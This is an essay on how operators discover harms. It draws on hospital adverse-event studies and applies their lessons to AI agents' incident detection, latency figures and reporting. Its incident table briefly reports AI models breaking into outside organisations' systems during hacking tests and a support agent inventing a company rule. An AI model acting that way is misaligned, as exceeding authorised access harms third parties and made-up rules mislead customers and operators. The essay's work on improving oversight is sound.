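Inspectors had enough information about 48 of the 94 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those 48 and made improvements after 11. State or federal rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events to outside bodies, but hospitals reported only 5 of those, plus 7 others voluntarily. Outside bodies therefore learned of 12 of the 266 events, not counting confidential reports to patient safety organisations. Public collections of AI incidents also depend on what operators and others choose to report, so they could be missing a similarly large share.

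### Three channels on one set of records

The classic comparison of ways to discover hospital harm is *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011). It tested three methods on the same 795 patients, admitted in October 2004 to three large US hospitals that had all invested heavily in patient safety.

The first method was a structured record review called the Global Trigger Tool, which HHS OIG adapted for its own studies. Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, go through a patient's closed record, including the discharge summary, medications, test results and staff notes. They look for triggers such as an order to stop a drug, an abnormal test result or the use of an antidote. An antidote might mean the patient received a dangerous dose, so the reviewer reads further to see what happened. A physician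 then examines the findings and signs off on them.

The second method used software to search the diagnosis codes in hospitals' administrative and billing data for a set list of complications. The third was each hospital's voluntary reporting system, in which staff report incidents.

| Severity of harm | Structured review | Billing data screen | Staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needing treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
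| Longer hospital stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needing treatment to save the patient's life | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

The structured review found 90% of the 393 events, the billing screen 9% and staff reports 1%.

The three totals add up to exactly 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers listed each event under only one method. If the methods didn't overlap, the structured review found only four of the eight deaths, and a screen that found a tenth as many events found the other four. In that case, an operator that replaced its weakest method of finding harm with its strongest could miss some of the worst cases.

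The 393 events also exclude any harm that all three methods missed. To get closer to the true total, a physician-led team at one of the hospitals reviewed all available information on the same patients, including their other health records. Of the patients the team judged to have been harmed, the structured review had identified 94.9%, the billing screen 5.8% and staff reports none. A broader screen of billing codes identified 46.6%, but it also wrongly flagged about one in ten of the unharmed patients.

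The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the Global Trigger Tool, partly funded the study, and all the authors had ties to the institute. But later work gives similar results. A 2016 review of the research, summarised in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, concluded that voluntary reporting finds about 4% as many events as a trigger-based review. At one hospital, triggers detected side effects of antifungal drugs at 37 times the rate that staff reports did, according to *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients* (2024).

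Researchers now use the method widely. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a 2025 systematic review, covers studies of more than 550,000 records from 932 hospitals. The results still depend on who reads the records and what they count. Reviewers agree in 83% to 94% of cases, and harm rates in the trigger studies that HHS OIG lists range from 9% of emergency department visits to 33% of hospital admissions.

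### Seen but not recognised

The inspectors also asked why the hospitals had not captured the missed events, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports the answers. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and described them as known complications or side effects. They found 20% hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease. Another 16% did not meet the hospital's criteria for reporting, which at several hospitals covered only serious injury or death. Staff conceded that their systems should have captured 8%, and they attributed 4% to harm after the patient had gone home.

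The evidence of most of these harms was therefore in the patient's record, but nobody had classified it as harm worth reporting. One hospital, for example, did not report a bowel infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it. The inspectors' physicians read the record and found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

This evidence has two weaknesses. A review of records can find only harms that left a trace in them, so harms that nobody observed are missing from the total as well as from the hospitals' systems. The staff's answers may also be unreliable, because they were asked in 2023 about events from 2018, and some, told by a federal inspector that their hospital had missed a harm, may have called it a known complication to avoid admitting an oversight.

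Some of the staff may have been right. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events Toolkit* (2023) defines harm as any undesirable clinical outcome caused by medical care, or by a failure to provide it, rather than by the underlying disease. This includes expected side effects that need treatment, but excludes near misses and most abnormal test results without symptoms.

ICD10monitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* objects to this definition. It describes a stroke patient who couldn't swallow and received a feeding tube, the standard treatment. The patient inhaled some of the feed and developed pneumonia, which the inspectors counted as harm although the hospital had done nothing wrong. The inspectors' physicians judged only 43% of the harm events preventable. Counting only preventable events would cut the share of patients harmed from 25% to 13%.

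A hospital has reason to record harms whether or not it deserves blame for them. If it never records pneumonia after tube feeding, it can't tell whether its rate is twice another hospital's.

The same problem can arise with an agent. Suppose a travel company expects its booking agent to get 2% of hotel dates wrong. Staff correct each wrong date when a customer mentions it, but don't log it because such errors are normal. If the rate doubles to 4%, the log will still be empty.

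The company could measure what its log misses by copying the inspectors' method. Suppose the agent made 10,000 bookings last year. Reviewers compare a random 400 with the customers' requests and find 20 with the wrong dates. This suggests about 500 such errors for the year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 310 to 760.

The reviewers then look for the 20 errors in the company's incident log and find three. The log's estimated sensitivity is therefore 15%, but with only 20 cases the true figure could plausibly be between 3% and 38%. The reviewers shouldn't see the log until they have finished reviewing the bookings, because they might otherwise look harder at those they already know are wrong.

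### Harms that may never surface

An independent review can count only the harms it can find. The classes below are inferences from the four conditions that every discovery must meet. No study has measured how common these classes are, and the examples are invented.

| Why the harm may stay hidden | Example | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The victim cannot know | A letting agency's AI agent can't read scanned payslips, so it rejects those applicants as having no income. They hear only that the flat has gone. | Someone sees the trace |
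| The loss is too small to pursue | A phone company's agent adds 4 cents to every monthly bill. | The news reaches the operator |
| The error resembles ordinary variation | A shop's ordering agent buys slightly too much milk, and the amount thrown away stays within its usual range. | Someone recognises the harm |
| No second record exists | A council's agent enters paper questionnaires about a bus route into a database and records blank answers as "no". Staff shred the paper the same day. | A trace survives |
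| The victim is outside and cannot identify the operator | An agent that collects prices overloads a small retailer's website. The owner sees only network addresses that belong to a cloud company. | The news reaches the operator |
| The records have expired | An agent deletes photographs that it mistakes for duplicates. A year later the backups are gone, and a colleague assumes that nobody ever took the pictures. | A trace survives |
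| The finder has reason to stay silent | An employee discovers that an agent they installed without permission has emailed a salary list to a customer. | The news reaches the operator |

To complain, a person must first notice the harm, and the rejected tenants don't. Hospital patients often lack information too. Hospitals told them about only around a third of the harm events, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. But a patient with an infection at least feels ill, while a rejected tenant has only an ordinary letter that gives no sign of harm.

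The letting agency could find the error by comparing the agent's rejection rates for applicants with scanned and digital payslips, and a large difference would be easy to see. But someone must first think of sorting the applications by file type, and the agency has no obvious reason to do so while it is filling its flats.

With two million customers, the phone company would be overcharging by €80,000 a month. Each customer loses 48 cents a year, too little to justify writing an email. The company sees the whole sum but has little reason to question it, because its accounts show the money as revenue. A consumer group or regulator that recalculated a few hundred bills would be more likely to recognise a systematic error.

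For the milk, a larger set of records would help. Suppose the shop usually throws away 8% of its milk, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points from week to week, and the agent's error raises the average to 9%. The manager would need about 31 weeks of figures for an 80% chance of distinguishing the increase from chance at the usual 5% significance level:

((1.96 + 0.84) × 2 ÷ 1)² ≈ 31

Suppose that 50 such shops use the same agent and that their figures vary independently. The chain's average normally varies by only about 0.28 points a week (2 ÷ √50), so a one-point increase would stand out in the first week or two. Hospital staff face the shop manager's problem when they try to tell harm from disease in a single patient. Comparing many similar patients could show that something is wrong, even if nobody can tell which of them the hospital harmed.

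More searching wouldn't help the council or the owner of the missing photographs, because the evidence no longer exists. The council could have prevented this by keeping the questionnaires until someone had compared a sample with the database. For the photographs, the agent's operator could keep a list of deleted files for longer than the files themselves, since a list takes far less space.

In the last two kinds of case, the overloaded website and the salary list, somebody already knows about the harm but the operator doesn't. The retailer could complain if the agent gave its operator's name and a contact address with every request to the website. The employee is more likely to come forward if the company has promised not to punish people who report their own mistakes.

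Obvious harms also go unreported. A report listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and sent a Medicare resident to hospital. An injury such as a broken hip is hard to mistake for ordinary variation. Someone had seen these injuries, and the homes still didn't report them, whether through carelessness or a wish to look safer.

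### What transcripts make easier

Agents' actions should take much less work to review than hospital care. The inspectors' physicians and nurses read the records of 770 patients, and HHS OIG published its comparison with the hospitals' reporting systems almost seven years after those patients had gone home. Anthropic's agents searched 141,006 transcripts of hacking tests in two days. Software also records every tool call in a full transcript automatically, whereas a patient's chart has only what staff and equipment happened to record.

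Some of this advantage comes from language models, and hospitals can use them too. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* reports one comparison in which a language model cut the time to review about 9,000 patients' charts from around nine weeks to ten minutes. In *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use an agent to search medical records for harm.

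Fast searches leave people with more flags to check. In another comparison from the same oncology review, a language model flagged about 95% of the hospital visits with an adverse event and correctly cleared about 94% of those without one. Yet only about 15% of its flags were correct, because adverse events were rare.

Harms may be even rarer among an agent's tasks. Suppose 100 of an operator's 100,000 transcripts contain a harmful action, and the operator's search is as accurate as that model. The search would correctly flag 95 transcripts and wrongly flag 5,994. A reviewer would have to check about 64 flags to find each real harm, and would be tempted to dismiss the next flag as another false alarm.

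An agent's transcript also often leaves out the results of what the agent did. A hospital chart usually covers days of a patient's care, so a reviewer can see the drug, the fall in blood pressure and the antidote, but an agent's transcript typically ends with the task. The letting agent's transcript might read "no proof of income, application rejected", which looks correct unless the reviewer opens the scanned payslip. The transcript wouldn't show that the applicant spent another three months looking for a flat.

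Operators can find some of the consequences by linking transcripts to later events. The inspectors had a physician review the case of every patient who returned within 30 days. An operator could likewise review any task after which someone reversed a payment, restored a file from backup or contacted customer support again within a month. Most companies already record these triggers. They wouldn't reveal harm to the rejected tenants, who have no reason to contact the agency again.

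## How the mix of channels changes the measured delay

Operators took anything from 90 minutes to 19 years to discover the harms in this table.

| Harm | First signal | Channel of discovery | Latency | Who could have known earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup credits a customer with $81 trillion | The amount on the entry screen | Reconciliation | About 90 minutes | The official who checked the entry |
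| Cursor's support agent invents a rule | The agent's emails stating the rule | Complaint | Three hours from the public post, longer from the first email | Anysphere, which had the sent emails |
| Any visitor can read and change Moltbook's database | Missing access rules, probably from launch | External notification | About 3 days | The founder, by testing the rules |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's disclosure | External notification | 7 to 9 days | OpenAI, which had the transcripts |
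| Gemini breaks into three companies | Wrong passwords tried at one company | External notification | 8 to 13 weeks | Irregular, which ran the tests |
| Claude breaks into three organisations | Transcripts of the attacks | Retrospective audit | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | Anthropic and Irregular |
| Claude breaks into another organisation | Repeated attempts to abort the test | Retrospective audit | 6 to 8 months | Anthropic |
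| Horizon shows false shortfalls | Branch managers' reports | Complaints, then a lawsuit | 19 years to the judgment, though some staff knew of bugs much earlier | The Post Office and Fujitsu |
| Sites built with Lovable expose data | Weak access rules on 170 sites | External notification | Different for each site | Lovable, by checking its own showcase |

In every case, the operator or its supplier could have found evidence on its own systems before recognising the harm. Outsiders could sometimes have seen evidence too. For example, OpenAI's agents sent commands to the machines they had taken over at Hugging Face through a dataset that was public at the time, and a script on those machines checked the dataset every five seconds.

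The cases differ mainly in whether anyone had a reason to look. Four of the rows describe nearly the same harm, a model breaking into outside systems during a hacking test, yet the delays range from a week to eight months. The Hugging Face break-in was by far the largest of these, which made it easier to notice. Anthropic discovered the January break-in after the ones from April because its first search had left out the January transcript.

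Hugging Face, the victim, detected the break-in through its own monitoring. No operator in the table discovered a harm that way, though there was often time to. According to Anthropic, each run in its four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### A thousand harms

Suppose a company's agent causes 1,000 harms, and the company has a full year to discover each one. It reconciles its accounts every month but has no routine check for harms that don't appear in them.

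| Kind of harm | Total | Found by day 30 | Found by day 90 | Found by day 365 | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money errors | 300 | 240 (80%) | 285 (95%) | 285 (95%) | 15 |
| Wrong answers to customers | 400 | 8 (2%) | 20 (5%) | 32 (8%) | 368 |
| Corrupted records | 200 | 10 (5%) | 40 (20%) | 100 (50%) | 100 |
| Harms to outsiders | 100 | 0 (0%) | 10 (10%) | 40 (40%) | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 258 | 355 | 457 | 543 |

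Money errors are 30% of the harms but 93% of those found by day 30 (240 of 258). A manager who sees only these early discoveries will think the agent mainly has trouble with payments. Wrong answers are the most common harm, but they make up only 3% of the discoveries by then.

After a year, the company has found 457 harms. The middle one in order of delay is the 229th, which it found within the first 30 days. The company can therefore truthfully report a median delay of less than 30 days, even though it still hasn't found 543 harms.

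The median for all 1,000 harms would be more than a year, because the company has found fewer than half of them. Some of the rest may be discovered later, and others never will be.

The overall figure also combines kinds of harm with very different delays. Among the harms found within a year, the median delay is under 30 days for money errors, between 30 and 90 days for wrong answers, and more than 90 days for corrupted records and harms to outsiders.

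If engineers fixed all the agent's payment errors and changed nothing else, the agent would cause 300 fewer harms and the company would find the others as fast as before. Its median delay would still rise from less than 30 days to more than 90, because it would find 172 harms in a year, only 70 of them by day 90.

A real company would know only about the 457 harms it had found. To estimate the rest, it would have to review a random sample of the agent's work, as in the hotel-booking example.

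### When a better or worse search changes the median

Adding or removing a channel can move the median in a misleading direction, as these small invented examples show.

| What the company does | Delays before, in days | Delays after, in days | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a daily check | 4, 6, 8, 10, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Closes an address for outsiders' reports | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 60, 90, 120, 200 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 25 | 15 |
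| Searches old transcripts for the first time | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 200, 300, 400, 500, 600, 700 | 20 | 200 |

Before the company added the daily check, it learned of all nine harms from complaints. Staff now find the four that are easiest to find on the first day, so complaints reveal only the other five. The median delay for complaints rises from 30 days to 50, although no customer complains later than before. A manager might wrongly conclude that the complaints team had become slower.

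The median for all nine harms also stays at 30 days. The improvement shows up only in the mean, which falls from about 31 days to 28.

Closing the address for outsiders' reports has the opposite effect. The company used to learn of four harms through it, all after at least 60 days. Without the address, the company never finds those harms, so they drop out of the calculation and the median delay falls by ten days.

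The same could happen in the 1,000-harm example. If discoveries within the first month were evenly spread, the median would be about 27 days. A company that found only the money errors would have a median of about 18 days, but it would make 172 fewer discoveries. A bonus for a short median delay would therefore reward managers for ignoring complaints.

Slow channels can also reveal the most expensive harms. In ACFE's study, the median loss was highest for frauds discovered through the police, probably in part because they had gone on the longest.

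A first search of old records makes detection look much worse. The company still finds its five recent harms as quickly as before, but it also finds six old ones, so its median delay rises from 20 days to 200. If the search clears the backlog, the median will fall back to 20 days the next year.

Anthropic's searches in the summer of 2026 show the same effect in a real case. More thorough searching turned up the missing transcripts in August, which raised the company's longest known latency from at most 114 days to at least six months. Better searches for long-hidden spies could likewise have contributed to the rise in Mandiant's median dwell time.

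Grouping harms by the date of the action, instead of the date of discovery, removes the distortion from old cases. The six old cases then count toward earlier years, and the median for this year's actions stays at 20 days. The company should also compare years over the same length of time, for example by counting the harms found within 90 days of the action, because older harms have had more time to be discovered.

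Grouping by date doesn't solve the problem of the closed address, because the median for this year's actions would still fall from 25 days to 15. The company would have to publish the number of discoveries next to the median, so that readers could see that discoveries had dropped from nine to five.

### Evidence on adding a channel

ACFE provides some large-scale evidence on whether extra channels shorten the delay. It compares frauds at organisations that had a particular control at the time with frauds at those that did not, and reports how common each control is at organisations with at least 100 employees and at smaller ones.

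| Control | Median duration with it | Median duration without it | Larger organisations that have it | Smaller organisations that have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 8 months | 16 months | 52% | 16% |
| Proactive data monitoring | 9 months | 16 months | 58% | 17% |
| Management review | 10 months | 18 months | 79% | 41% |
| Hotline | 12 months | 17 months | 85% | 24% |
| Code of conduct | 12 months | 18 months | 95% | 57% |
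| Employee support programmes | 12 months | 12 months | 73% | 23% |

Frauds lasted half as long at organisations with surprise audits, but the audits may not have caused the whole difference. Frauds were also 33% shorter at organisations with a code of conduct, even though a code does not itself detect fraud. That reduction is slightly larger than the 29% associated with a hotline.

Organisations with a code also have auditors, hotlines and other controls, and these are a more likely explanation for much of the difference than the code itself, though a code might encourage employees to report what they see. Larger organisations are more likely to have each control in the table, so each comparison is partly between large and small organisations.

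Employee support programmes help staff with personal problems such as debt. Frauds lasted as long at organisations with these programmes as at those without, but the median loss was 36% lower. This could mean that the programmes limit how much people steal, or that well-run organisations tend to have them.

ACFE also overstates the effect of fraud awareness training. It says employees at organisations that provided this training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because they made up 71% of the employees who submitted one. But 67% of the victim organisations provided the training, so if it had no effect and the organisations were otherwise alike, about 67% of these tips would still have come from their employees. On these figures, the training raised the chance of such a tip by only about a fifth.

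Following the same organisations over time would be a better test. In ACFE's study, 80% of victims changed their controls after the fraud. Of those, 36% introduced proactive data monitoring and 28% surprise audits, so researchers could compare frauds that began before the change with those that began after it.

That comparison would probably overstate how well the new controls work. The organisations that changed their controls had a median loss of $120,000, compared with $50,000 for the others. After an unusually bad fraud, the next one is likely to be smaller and shorter even if the new control does nothing.

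A chain of shops could avoid this problem by introducing a daily check at three of its twelve branches each quarter, in random order. Each branch would provide figures from before and after the check began, and the branches still waiting would show whether delays were falling without it.

The trend across ACFE's editions isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The median duration fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 12 months in 2022 and has stayed there since. Between 2016 and 2026 the share of organisations giving fraud training rose from about half to about two thirds, but many other things also changed.

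Hugging Face improved its alerts after the July break-in, which unfolded over a weekend, so that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day. This should help, but the company's disclosure gives no earlier response time for comparison.

### A completed incident record

An operator can correct for many of these distortions if it records more than a single date and channel for each harm. In the invented record below, a furniture shop's agent mistook two customers called M. Keller for one person while removing duplicates from the customer list.

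| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Corrupted record |
| Affected party | Maria Keller, a customer |
| Action | 4 May: the agent merges Maria's record with Martin Keller's |
| Start of damage | 19 May: a courier delivers Maria's €640 table to Martin |
| First signal | 21 May, complaint: Martin sends the table back, and warehouse staff write "not ordered" and put it on a shelf |
| Second signal | 2 June, complaint: Maria emails to ask where her table is, and the shop's support agent replies that it has arrived |
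| Third signal | 9 June, reconciliation: an accountant sees a return without a refund and labels it a timing difference |
| Discovery | 26 June, complaint: Maria phones, and an employee sees that two people share one record |
| Attribution | 3 July: an engineer finds the merger in the agent's transcript |
| Evidence lost | The agent overwrote Maria's address, but a backup from 1 May still has it |
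| Who could have known earlier | Warehouse staff on 21 May, the accountant on 9 June |
| Search for similar harms | 6 July: the engineer finds 11 other wrongly merged records, 3 of which have led to wrong deliveries |

If the record included only the action, the discovery and the final channel, it would show a complaint after 53 days. The shop might conclude that its customers were slow to complain. The other entries show that the shop had its first evidence after 17 days and didn't understand it for another 36 days.

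The list of signals also suggests cheaper fixes than a new monitoring system. The warehouse could send every item marked "not ordered" to someone who can look up the order. The accountant's check did find a difference, so the shop should change how staff explain differences before it pays for more frequent checks.

Even a minor signal may be worth recording, because a routine malware alert could be the only warning before a much more serious attack. Mandiant found that when one group of intruders handed a victim's system to another in 2025, the median time between the first break-in and the handover was 22 seconds.

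Each of the 11 other merged records needs its own entry, with retrospective audit as the channel. Some may be months old, which would raise the shop's median delay. If the shop counts the faulty merging as a single harm, it will report one delay instead of twelve.

AI laboratories also have to choose what to count as one incident. Irregular regards the break-ins at four laboratories as one issue, according to Constantin, while Anthropic counts four incidents in seven runs for its own models alone. Either choice can be reasonable, but an operator that changes its unit from one year to the next will also change its median delay.

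Operators also need a fixed rule for what counts as a harm. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google said Gemini's break-ins caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment. Google's Heather Adkins said "the model acted appropriately" (Kerns). An operator that recorded only incidents with proven damage would leave out all three break-ins, whereas one that recorded every unauthorised login would include them.

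### What to publish

The shop's yearly report should count each kind of harm separately, grouped by the quarter in which the agent acted. For each group, it should show how many harms the shop had found after 30, 90 and 365 days, and through which channels. If it gives a median, it should say that the median covers only the harms the shop has found.

A report on these delays should also name the kinds of harm that no existing channel could reveal. Suppose the shop's agent tells some website visitors that a sofa is too wide for their room when it would fit. They buy one elsewhere, so they have no reason to complain, the shop has no payment to reconcile, and no outside researcher sees the chats. The report should list "no channel" for this harm, because "0 wrong measurements" would make the agent's advice on fit look like the safest part of the business.

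The shop can start this list from the known reasons harms stay hidden, such as victims who can't know about them and expired records. For each kind of harm on the list, the shop should say whether it plans to create a channel. For example, an employee could check the sofa measurements in a random sample of chats each month.
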